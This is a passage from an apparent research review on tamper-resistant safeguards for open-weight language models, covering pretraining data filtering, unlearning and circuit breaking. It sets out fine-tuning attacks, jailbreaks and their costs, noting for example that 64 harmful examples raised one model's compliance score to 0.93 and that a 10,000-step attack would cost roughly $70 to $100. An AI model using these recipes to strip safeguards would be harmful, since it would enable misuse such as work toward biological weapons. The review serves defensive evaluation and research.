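The other six works used between 8 and 1,570 steps. Each number is the highest value in any of a work's experiments, so the products may combine settings from different runs and are upper limits.

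O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest of the three attacks by both steps and sequences, but how much larger depends heavily on the measure. They used 20 times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but only 2.5 times as many sequences. They used about three times as many steps as Łucki and colleagues and over 50 times as many sequences.

A small budget can be enough for a severe test. O'Brien and colleagues cite Che and colleagues among the teams that undid existing safeguards, and Che's team used attacks of at most 16 steps. Che and colleagues also found that the success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out jailbreaks. A short fine-tuning run can therefore give some indication of whether untried jailbreaks would work.

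For a safeguard that survives, the numbers show only how far the testers went before they stopped.

### What the largest budget costs

In the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, each step used 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most 32,768 tokens in total. Ten thousand full steps would total 328 million tokens. The reported total is 305 million, so either the run was slightly shorter or some sequences were not full. The model went through the papers twice, so it saw about 150 million distinct tokens. Pretraining had used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack.

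The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours if that is the time for one run. Pretraining one of the models took about 15,600 chip-hours on H100s, which do this kind of arithmetic at about the same speed. The attack therefore used about 0.2% as many chip-hours as pretraining, but only 0.06% as many tokens, probably because a small fine-tuning run uses the hardware less efficiently. Assuming chips rent for two to three dollars an hour, the attack would cost $70 to $100 and pretraining $31,000 to $47,000.

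Tamirisa and colleagues suggest an upper limit for budgets by assuming that an attacker will not use a significant fraction of the pretraining computation, because with that much the attacker could train a model without safeguards. The tested budget is far below this limit. One per cent of the pretraining computation would cover about 46,000 steps of the same kind. Forty runs of 10,000 steps, enough to try many settings, would take 1,360 chip-hours, or about 9% of pretraining.

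O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. They suggest that good data may be the scarcer resource. WMDP's developers put the cost of their collection of questions and papers, which includes WMDP-Bio, at over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues infer that a dataset for an attack might require considerable expert help and cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times as much as the fine-tuning itself.

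Data may not hold an attacker back that much. The $200,000 also paid for thousands of exam questions and for material on chemistry and computer security. The biology papers come from PubMed, a public index of research, so the money went toward selecting them rather than obtaining secret text. It also has to be spent only once, because if a finished dataset leaks or its makers publish it, the next attacker gets it for free.

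The choice of fine-tuning data also supports O'Brien and colleagues, because it favored the attacker even though the computing budget was small. The papers they used are a fairly harmless proxy for truly dangerous material, which may be much harder to find and to judge. The papers also suited the test unusually well, because they include sources from which the WMDP team wrote its questions. An attacker with less suitable data would probably make slower progress.

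It is still unclear how much data quality matters, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the attack with less carefully selected biology text and the same number of steps would test this directly. If the score rose almost as fast, data would be a minor obstacle for attackers. It already is for attacks on refusal-based safeguards. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on just 64 harmful examples and raised its StrongREJECT score to 0.93. StrongREJECT scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how far they comply and how specific and convincing they are.

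### Standard test suites

A standard suite makes budgets comparable by running the same attacks on every model. TamperBench has nine, including fine-tuning on harmless data, fine-tuning on harmful data and changes to internal representations. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings for each attack on each of 21 models, or 7,560 trials in all, and kept the most harmful result that stayed within a limit on lost accuracy. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT after at least one attack.

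The suite also shows that a smaller attack budget can make a defence look successful when it fails against a stronger attack. Hossain and colleagues tested Booster, a defence that aims to reduce the effect of harmful training steps, on Qwen3-8B. They first tuned the defence against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps and data that was only 2% harmful. They then searched again for the best attack settings against the defended model, as a real attacker would. Booster lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under the weak attack, but every defended model in this experiment still scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack.

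Hossain and colleagues have so far used TamperBench to test safeguards that make models refuse. They say it can also evaluate safeguards that keep a model ignorant, such as pretraining filters, but they have not tested these yet. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether removing knowledge from the pretraining data works.

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, do measure knowledge. They object to tests that look at a model only before and after an attack. A model that stays safe for 400 steps has resisted much more than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. They therefore test each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At step t they calculate

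resistance(t) = (1 − accuracy on WMDP-Bio) × average accuracy on general tests

and use the area under this curve as the model's overall score. Multiplying the two parts means that a model gets little credit for forgetting biology if it has forgotten everything else too. The TAR model came last of eleven because its general ability had collapsed.

The method checks the model only every 100 steps, so a failure at step 10 looks the same as one at step 90. Each check uses only 100 questions per test, which gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. A single score also combines what a model knew at the start with how well it resisted tampering. The two highest-ranked models, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, had no special defence against tampering. To measure how much a safeguard contributes, a tester has to also attack an otherwise identical model without it.

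### Attacking the control model as well

If poor settings or irrelevant data prevent the protected model from changing, they will usually prevent the control model from changing too. Attacking both models therefore shows whether the attack itself was too weak. The tester plots each model's score against the amount of fine-tuning and measures how much more the protected model needs to reach the same score as the control.

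Suppose a control model complies with 80% of harmful requests after 50 steps and the protected model does so after 200, but both comply with 95% after 1,000. A single test at the end would find no difference, while plotting compliance against steps would show that the safeguard quadrupled the number of steps needed to reach 80%. This may still give the public little protection. At the speed of the runs by O'Brien and colleagues, the extra 150 steps would take half a chip-hour and cost little more than a dollar. A tester should therefore report the absolute cost as well as the ratio.

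The comparison works differently for a knowledge filter, because the unfiltered control model has the knowledge from the start. Its score before the attack, about 43% for O'Brien and colleagues, becomes the target, and the tester measures how much training the filtered model needs to reach it. The control model's curve is still useful because it shows how much a model can learn from the attacker's data. If an attack raised the filtered model from 34% to 43% and the control model from 43% to 50%, the filtered model would match the control model's original score, so the filter would no longer keep that level of knowledge from the attacker. But the filtered model would still score 7 points lower than the control model after the same attack.

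If the filtered model never reaches the target, the tester learns only that the model needs more training than the budget allowed. Extrapolating the curve beyond the last measurement is risky because learning may speed up or level off.

Learning curves can also help distinguish new learning from the recovery of hidden knowledge. Two models might both score 25% on a biology test, one because it never saw the material and the other because its developers tried to make it forget. If the second reaches 60% within a few hundred fine-tuning steps while the first barely improves, the second had probably kept much of the knowledge. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data can serve as the model that never saw the material.

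The type of text that restores a score is further evidence of whether the model still held the knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on text about general biology, a subject its developers had wanted it to retain, and this largely restored its score on WMDP-Bio. Such text may contain some of the answers, but much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on encyclopedia text and saw a similar recovery in those protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the internal processing of dangerous material. The scores of their filtered models did not change.

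An attack of 16 steps on 128 examples can be a serious test of unlearning, since the examples may only have to bring back what the model already knows. It would be a very weak test of a pretraining data filter, because so few examples could hardly teach a model virology. An attacker can still teach a filtered model the subject, but the amount of fine-tuning needed depends on the quality of the attacker's data and how quickly the model learns. More capable models may learn faster from the same data, so the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues tested on models with 6.9 billion parameters may not be a safe estimate for larger ones.

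## Experiments that filter dangerous knowledge and then attack the model

The 10,000-step attack was part of a larger experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with and without a filter, then tried many ways to restore the missing biology knowledge. Other teams have since filtered single tokens instead of documents, confined knowledge to removable weights, and attacked the Deep Ignorance models again. Most results suggest that a model relearns a filtered subject more slowly than one it was only trained to suppress. The teams disagree about how much more slowly, and one disputes that the difference shows real ignorance.

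### Building the Deep Ignorance models

Every model in the experiment has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Half of the midtraining data was fresh web pages, and the rest was mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instruction data. O'Brien and colleagues included more science than a comparable recipe does so that the unfiltered model would learn enough biology for filtering to make a measurable difference. They trained only until that model reached about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test.

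They made the keyword list by having a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on biology relevant to weapons, then keeping 6,178 terms that were fairly specific to such papers. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples can then review the flagged documents. Even with the classifier used throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

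The strong filter skips the classifier and deletes every document the keyword list flags, removing 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining documents the same way but uses the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96%. The two filtered models' training data therefore differs only in the last 50 billion tokens.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. In one labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even the classifier made odd mistakes. For example, the weak filter removed a news report about oil prices and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short.

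### Scores before any attack

O'Brien and colleagues tested every combination of the two filtering methods. The first column of scores below covers the 868 questions left after they removed those that models could guess from the options alone. For the second, they hid the options, calculated the length-adjusted probability the model gave each of the four answers, and counted the answer with the highest as the model's choice. This method works for 1,076 of the questions. The last column averages four tests of general ability.

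| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords (strong filter) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier (weak filter) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
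| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The filtered models did no better than the 25% expected from random guessing when the options were hidden, but stayed well above it when the options were shown. They may have used hints in the options, since the correction removed only questions that all three test models had guessed. But they may also have retained some knowledge too weak to show without the options.

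The correction reduced the apparent effect of the filters from 12 or 13 points to 8 or 9. On the full test, the unfiltered model scored 53%, the weakly filtered one 41% and the strongly filtered one 40%.

General ability hardly changed, and differences of a point or two could come from chance variation between training runs. The choice of filter made little difference to the biology scores, so a developer can keep much of the harmless text without losing much protection.

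The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that was trained on far more text, scored 65% on the corrected questions. The experiment doesn't show how much the same filter would lower the score of a model that would otherwise reach 65%.

### Circuit breaking under the same attack

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected copies of the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which earlier tests had found to be among the most tamper-resistant post-training methods. Circuit breaking trains small LoRA corrections at several layers. These corrections leave the model's internal activations unchanged on harmless text, but on dangerous text they turn the activations at right angles to their original direction so that later layers can't use them. A second version adds latent adversarial training, in which an adversary alters the activations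 to bring back the dangerous answers while the model learns to resist.

Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally good. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score further, but filtering did better when the answer options were hidden.

O'Brien and colleagues report that every model improved when fine-tuned on the biology papers. The models with circuit breaking were back at the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training, but the filtered models were still noticeably below it after all 10,000 steps. The paper plots these scores but does not tabulate them. Because the unfiltered model also improved, the remaining gap does not by itself show that the filtered models stayed below 43%, where the unfiltered model started. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering delays an attacker, and they expect enough good data to restore the knowledge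 eventually.

The contrast was clearer after harmless fine-tuning, where training on encyclopedia text alone undid circuit breaking but not the effect of filtering. A company that fine-tuned an open model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, while the effect of filtering would probably survive.

Circuit breaking held up better than filtering when the prompt contained 16 example questions with answers. Direct manipulation of the activations was also surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack taught the models general tricks for multiple choice rather than biology. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model improved its resistance to both attacks.

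### A re-test of the filtered models

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute what slow relearning proves, pointing out that two sets of weights can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds.

A model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, behaves identically with a = b = 1 and with a = 10 and b = 0.1, because the product is 1 in both cases. A gradient step changes a in proportion to b and b in proportion to a, so a small step changes the product in proportion to a² + b². That sum is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the second model learns about 50 times as fast at the same learning rate. With only two weights, an attacker could get the same speed by raising the learning rate, but in a large network, rescaling also changes how fast some weights learn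 relative to others.

Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to the strongly filtered and unfiltered Deep Ignorance models, then fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps with three random seeds. Without rescaling, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. Rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy to 69.3%. A different rescaling slowed the unfiltered model's learning so much that it scored 42.7% on held-out questions, slightly below the original filtered model's 45.3%, even though it kept everything it had learned in pretraining.

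The result from the slowed model is the more damaging one for O'Brien and colleagues. If a model trained on the biology papers can be made to look as resistant as one that wasn't, slow relearning alone cannot show that the knowledge is absent.

The evidence that filtering gives no protection is weaker. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model scored 60.0%, but with three runs per model, the true difference could be close to zero or well above six points. Only the filtered model was rescaled, and a suitable rescaling might also speed up the unfiltered model's learning. The attack was short, and training on test questions can teach a model shortcuts in the test as well as the biology. The exact relation between rescaling and learning speed holds for plain gradient descent, but many people fine-tune with methods that adapt the step size for each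 weight.

Rosati and colleagues make a stronger claim early in their paper than in its discussion. They first call the Deep Ignorance results artifacts of how the weights happen to represent the model. In the discussion, they say only that removing information cannot by itself guarantee resistance, and that filtering may still slow an attack. Their experiment better supports the weaker claim.

They also prove that a model can be ignorant of a task and still learn it in one step. The input is either 1 or −1, and the correct answer equals the input. The model multiplies the input by a weight that starts at zero, so its output is always zero, but a single gradient step sets the weight to 1. Real virology is much harder to learn, but there too the time a filtered model needs depends partly on what it has learned from neighbouring subjects. A tester should therefore try several forms of the same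 weights as well as several learning rates, and judge a safeguard by the fastest attack.

### Dangerous facts in the prompt

An attacker may be able to supply the filtered knowledge in the prompt instead of changing the model's weights. Many assistants now search the web before they answer, which could also supply it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore wrote 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt.

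The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but close to the unfiltered model when given them. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the abstracts because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text, whatever its source. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no model, including those with both filtering and circuit breaking, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

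This test gives the attacker a perfect search result, because each abstract contains the answer. Someone planning a weapon would first have to find the right papers, and could then read them without a model's help, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. A capable model could still explain the papers, combine them and correct mistakes in a plan, but the multiple-choice test doesn't measure these skills.

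A developer that keeps the weights private could use this weakness to control access, by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for approved researchers. If the weights are open, anyone can attach their own database.

### Adding false documents

Teaching a model falsehoods might slow an attacker more than only leaving out the truth. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the biology papers in two ways and mixed the rewritten papers into the midtraining data. One version contained subtle errors that a layperson wouldn't notice. In an example they gave the rewriting model to imitate, the anthrax bacterium has a misspelled name and the wrong shape. The other version kept each paper's topic but filled the text with nonsense about the parts of a cell.

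The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly on multiple-choice questions. On the other tests they gave no benefit, and they often raised the filtered models' biology scores. False statements can't teach correct facts directly, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models more familiar with the vocabulary of biology and so better at guessing. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced errors that contradicted one another, so the models didn't learn a consistent false account. A set of documents that repeated the same errors might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

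### Filtering tokens instead of documents

The keyword list keeps or deletes whole documents, so it deletes a long news article over two flagged terms and may keep a page with one dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford tested whether marking individual tokens avoids both errors. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they removed medicine and tried to keep biology, because the models they could train were too small to show any difference in truly dangerous abilities.

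To label individual tokens, they first used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, and marked tokens that strongly activated several medical features. They then trained a classifier on a much smaller language model to reproduce these labels, because running the autoencoder on an entire pretraining corpus would have taken too much computation.

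Rathi and Radford filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens in tests with 521-million-parameter models. Filtering tokens made the models worse at predicting medical text by as much as filtering documents did, but it harmed their prediction of biology text less.

They also trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With medical tokens replaced by placeholders in training, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, so the loss of knowledge does not appear to be limited to very small ones.

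That does not show how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford therefore fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. For each model they chose the learning rate that got there fastest, a stronger attack than using the single rate that O'Brien and colleagues reported. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of unwanted text towards a random direction.

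| Safeguard on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Tokens needed to undo it, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, with medical tokens visible but excluded from the loss | 3 |
| Token filtering, with medical tokens replaced by placeholders | 13 |

All three filters lasted longer than unlearning, as O'Brien and colleagues also found. But undoing document filtering, the method used for Deep Ignorance, took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report an advantage of more than ten times over circuit breaking. The two experiments differ in subject, model size, unlearning method, filter and measure of success, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a 2026 paper on biological models, cites both experiments for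 the claim that filtering takes "orders of magnitude" more fine-tuning computation to undo. Rathi and Radford's numbers don't support that claim for document filtering, and barely reach one order of magnitude for their best method.

As models grew, an attacker needed a smaller share of the pretraining computation to restore the filtered knowledge through relearning. This share fell even faster for RMU, so filtering's relative advantage over RMU increased with model size.

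*Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, offers further evidence that a small part of the text matters most. Its developers fine-tuned the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the collection of biology papers, and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's biology performance. Repeating the training without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the loss on the biology evaluation by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for leaving out a random 10%.

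A filter that finds those influential tokens could achieve the same effect by removing much less text. The result also suggests that an attacker with well-chosen data could relearn the subject from fewer tokens, although the *Bergson* experiment didn't test a shorter attack.

### Other ways to keep knowledge out of the weights

Filtering requires a developer to find the dangerous text before training begins. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, instead start from a model that already has the knowledge. They suppress the unwanted answers with ordinary unlearning, then train a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new model learns the wanted behaviour from those outputs but has none of the old weights, where the unwanted knowledge could survive.

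One of their comparisons shows why the fresh start matters. They took a model that had the knowledge and trained it to imitate the answers of a second model that had never been trained on that material. This is an ideal form of unlearning, because the second model has none of the knowledge. But a few steps of fine-tuning still brought the knowledge back, so the imitation had not removed it from the first model's weights.

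Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues propose UNDO, which adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. The copy keeps part of its earlier training, so it doesn't have to learn everything again. They report more durable unlearning on the WMDP tests as well. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the models had at most 500 million parameters and the attacks lasted at most 500 steps, so these results are little evidence of how UNDO would withstand a long attack on a large model.

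In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) keep the dangerous text in the corpus but try to control where the model stores what it learns from it. They divide the weights into a group to keep and a group to remove. When the model trains on dangerous text, only the removable weights change. When it trains on ordinary text, they set the removable weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero permanently.

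This method is appealing because no filter finds all dangerous text. Rathi and Radford explain that the whole model can learn from a document that an ordinary filter misses, whereas with this method the model might learn to send unlabelled dangerous text to the removable weights because it resembles the labelled text. The developer could also keep a private copy with the removable weights intact for approved users.

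The separation has to begin early. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied Shilov and colleagues' rule for dangerous text to an already pretrained model, adding new components to receive the dangerous knowledge. After the researchers removed those components, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP. The rule had kept new dangerous knowledge out of the old weights but had not removed what they already held.

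In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with active suppression. They pretrain on a corpus without medical text and periodically take gradient ascent steps, which adjust the weights to make unwanted text harder to predict. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers to undo this combination as to undo filtering alone, where undoing means matching an unfiltered model's predictions. Stronger suppression also made the model worse at predicting the text it was meant to keep, but this trade-off improved with model size.

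The filter had already removed the medical documents, so the extra delay must come from something else. The suppression may erase medical knowledge that the model picked up from other text, or it may leave the weights in a state from which medicine is slow to learn. In the second case, the objection from Rosati and colleagues applies especially strongly, and an attacker might recover some of the lost learning speed by rescaling the weights.

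### Models of proteins and genomes

Some of the models most relevant to biological weapons are trained on biological sequences rather than ordinary text. Protein language models learn to predict the amino acid sequences of proteins, and genome models learn to predict DNA sequences. Researchers usually publish the weights of these models, so filtering their training data could be especially useful.

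*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* tested data filtering on models based on ESM-2, a family of protein models. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks about viral proteins in particular. Larger models tended to lose more of this ability, as Rathi and Radford found for medical text.

The results for Evo 2, a genome model, are less encouraging. Its developers also filtered its training data, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that its internal activations still contained information about how virulent influenza viruses are. The researchers trained simple predictors on the activations, and the best one did 77% better than the best predictor trained on an ordinary language model's activations. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on influenza sequences improved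 the result by only about 5%, so most of the useful information was there before fine-tuning.

The model may have learned general patterns from other genomes that also apply to influenza. If so, a better filter for influenza sequences would not remove the harmful ability, which comes from data that a developer wants to keep. Facts about a particular experiment are easier to exclude because few other documents contain them. The good results on WMDP-Bio may therefore not extend to dangerous abilities that a model can learn from harmless data.

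### Filtered models after post-training

O'Brien and colleagues tested the Deep Ignorance models without formal instruction tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning. They therefore have only indirect evidence that the filter's effect would survive a developer's post-training, namely that neither the encyclopedia text nor the practice with exam-style questions restored the missing biology knowledge. The midtraining mixture also contained 8.4 billion tokens of instruction data, so the models already had some practice in answering questions.

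These checks leave out one important way the knowledge could return, which is through unfiltered post-training data. O'Brien and colleagues screened the exam questions with their keyword list before training on them, but a developer's real post-training data might contain biology questions, scientific papers or answers from an unfiltered model. Even a small amount of such text could matter if, as the *Bergson* result suggests, a few tokens carry most of the information. Developers would have to apply the same filter at every later stage of training.

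Rathi and Radford provide more direct evidence, at least for instruction tuning. After they trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, the filtered ones scored around chance on two medical exams. They also gave the models chat training and asked them common health questions. Another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general requests.

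A model that lacks the filtered knowledge can still mislead people by answering confidently, so a developer will usually want it to refuse. Earlier studies of toxicity raised the concern that a model can't learn to refuse what it doesn't recognise. Rathi and Radford tested this by training the chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with placeholders refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the general ones. The document-filtered model refused harmless general requests almost as often as health questions.

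These results suggest that a model can refuse just by noticing that a subject is unfamiliar. Toxic requests use familiar words, so the same approach may not work for them. It also gives a developer little control within the filtered subject, because the models had trouble telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer who wanted an assistant to discuss vaccines but refuse questions about making a virus more contagious would need the model to make a finer distinction.

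Neither team put its filtered models through preference training or reinforcement learning. Those stages could matter even if their data contained no dangerous biology. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at reasoning and using search tools, and a filtered model with these skills might need fewer facts in its weights. To test this, researchers would have to give filtered and unfiltered models the same full post-training, then repeat both the fine-tuning attack and the test with papers in the prompt.

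## Experiments that filter or rewrite toxic and harmful text

Toxic and harmful text is harder to isolate than biology text relevant to weapons, so researchers have tried rewriting, tagging and answering it as well as deleting it. Deletion alone has usually worked poorly once post-training begins. Combinations of the other methods have held up better, at least through harmless fine-tuning, although much of the evidence comes from one family of small models.

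### Teaching preferences early or late

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared models that learned preferences from the start with models that learned them after training on ordinary text. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, which is tiny by today's standards. The preferences came from automatic scorers. A classifier estimated the probability that each sentence in the corpus was toxic, and other scorers counted personal details, such as phone numbers, and breaches of Python's style guide.

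Conditional training was the best method overall. It puts a "good" marker before each sentence that scores well enough and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model trains on all the text and learns which kind follows each marker, and every generation then starts with the "good" marker. Its generated text had an average toxicity of 0.0011 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0141 after standard pretraining. Deleting the worst documents ranked first or second on all three tasks, but on two of them it reduced general ability more than any other method.

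Korbak and colleagues tested late correction by training models normally on the first 50% or 90% of the tokens and using conditional training for the rest. All the models trained on the same text in the same order, but those that switched late saw markers on only half or a tenth of it. Neither matched the model with markers throughout on any of the three tasks. On personal details, the model with markers throughout produced 0.0013 detected items per character, compared with 0.0018 for the model that switched halfway. The model that switched at 90% apparently scored 0.0023, although the paper gives the length of that run as 3.3 billion tokens, probably a mistake for 330 million. Starting early also helped against hostile prompts. Another language model searching for prompts that would draw out personal details needed ten rounds against the model with markers throughout to do as well as it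 did in one round against a model that switched late.

This is evidence about when to teach a preference, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned their models on text classification, but they used those runs to measure accuracy, not toxicity. Models that started later also had less training with the markers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of training. The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the results, so the results would understate any kind of toxicity it tends to miss. The late correction used supervised training. The team also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because the results were not competitive, so the experiment provides little evidence about RLHF as developers now use it.

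### Attack success at three stages

Maini and colleagues followed their 1.7-billion-parameter models through later training and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Instruction tuning used ordinary conversations and two public safety datasets. Refusals made up roughly a tenth of the mixture, so the control model also learned to refuse. The last stage was supervised training on GSM8K, a dataset of math word problems.

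| Stage | Standard pretraining | Full set of safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After instruction tuning | near zero | near zero |
| After training on GSM8K | 38.8% | 8.4% |

The paper's abstract reports the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% without the training stage at which it was measured. Both rates were measured after the mathematics training, so they don't describe the base models or the assistants a developer would release.

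Testing the models only after instruction tuning would have shown no benefit from the pretraining measures, because both refused nearly every harmful request. The difference between them reappeared only when further training on harmless mathematics data weakened the refusals. The size of that change is a little uncertain. Maini and colleagues describe the rates of harmful responses after instruction tuning as near zero, but they also write that the mathematics training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which implies that it was about 10% beforehand.

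The gap was 33 points in the base models and 30.4 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K, so about 92% of it remained. In log-odds, it grew slightly, from 1.85 to 1.93. Both calculations are rough because the base models and the assistants were given different tests. Some of the rates may also come from ordinary sampling and others from SafeBeam, the modified search that steers away from the warning token.

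The two models' post-training differed slightly. Models that had trained on warning tokens also saw some tagged harmful answers during instruction tuning, to keep them recognising the token. Maini and colleagues partly tested whether this difference mattered by giving a model with standard pretraining tagged examples during instruction tuning only. After the mathematics training, that model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for the model trained on the tags from pretraining onward. The extra examples can therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

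They also built up the recipe one step at a time and tested each version after GSM8K.

| Pretraining text | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that score 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus essays on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tokens | about 8% |

Deleting every page with any suspicion of harm left the model less safe than leaving the data unfiltered. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on safe pages never learns how to respond to harmful ones. The 5-point difference could be chance if each row comes from a single pretraining run, so this result needs support from other experiments. The fall from 43.8% to 20.0% as the team added rewritten pages, refusals and essays is less likely to be chance.

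The team credits the essays on ethics with the largest gain, but its own numbers don't support this. The essays lowered the rate by 5.1 points, while the rewritten pages lowered it by 10.2, the refusals by 8.5 and the warning tokens by about 12. The essays might have achieved more on their own, since they came after two other measures had already removed much of the problem. The comparison also doesn't show how well each measure lasted, because it covers only the final stage. Rewriting could have had a large initial effect that mostly faded, or a small one that lasted.

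The warning tokens are most useful when SafeBeam uses them. If the 8% rate was measured with SafeBeam, ordinary sampling might give a rate closer to 20%. Maini and colleagues also tried inserting the token at 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% worked best.

A model can score well on all these tests by refusing too much. Maini and colleagues therefore tested the models on 300 harmless requests that touch on controversial subjects. They report that the safety measures did not reduce helpfulness, although they mention a modest downside from excessive refusal in their introduction. On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the models with rewritten text did about as well as the control.

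### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues used the same measures and model size to study the effect of starting the measures at different times. They trained each model only on pages that a classifier had judged safe until they introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. Another model trained only on safe pages throughout. All of the models then went through the same instruction tuning and one pass over GSM8K. A second set of models received the rewritten text and refusals but no tags.

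Sam and colleagues report attack success rates in plots, not tables, so the table here gives the starting points they found safest at each stage. The last row covers GCG, an automated jailbreak that searches for a string of tokens to append to a harmful request so that the model complies.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
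| After training on GSM8K | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| GCG jailbreak | little difference | 20% or 60% |

Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained without the safety measures was the least safe. The differences between models that started the measures at different times were clearest after fine-tuning on GSM8K, so a developer who tested only base models or finished assistants would have learned less about when to start them.

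The paper's abstract recommends starting early, which is sound advice compared with starting very late or not at all, but that doesn't make the first token the best place to start. Under ordinary sampling, starting at 20% was among the safest choices at all three training stages, while starting at 0% was competitive only after the mathematics training. With SafeBeam, the earliest start did best on ordinary harmful requests but not against GCG. The ordinary-sampling results matter more for an open model because its users choose the search method.

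Starting earlier also means more safety data. A model that starts at 0% trains with the safety measures for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% has them for only the last 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hold this amount constant, so the early start's advantage under SafeBeam may come from more practice with the warning token. More safety data cannot explain why models that started later did better under ordinary sampling, since they saw less of it. A period of safe text at the beginning may have helped them, or the full amount of rewritten text may have been more than the model needed.

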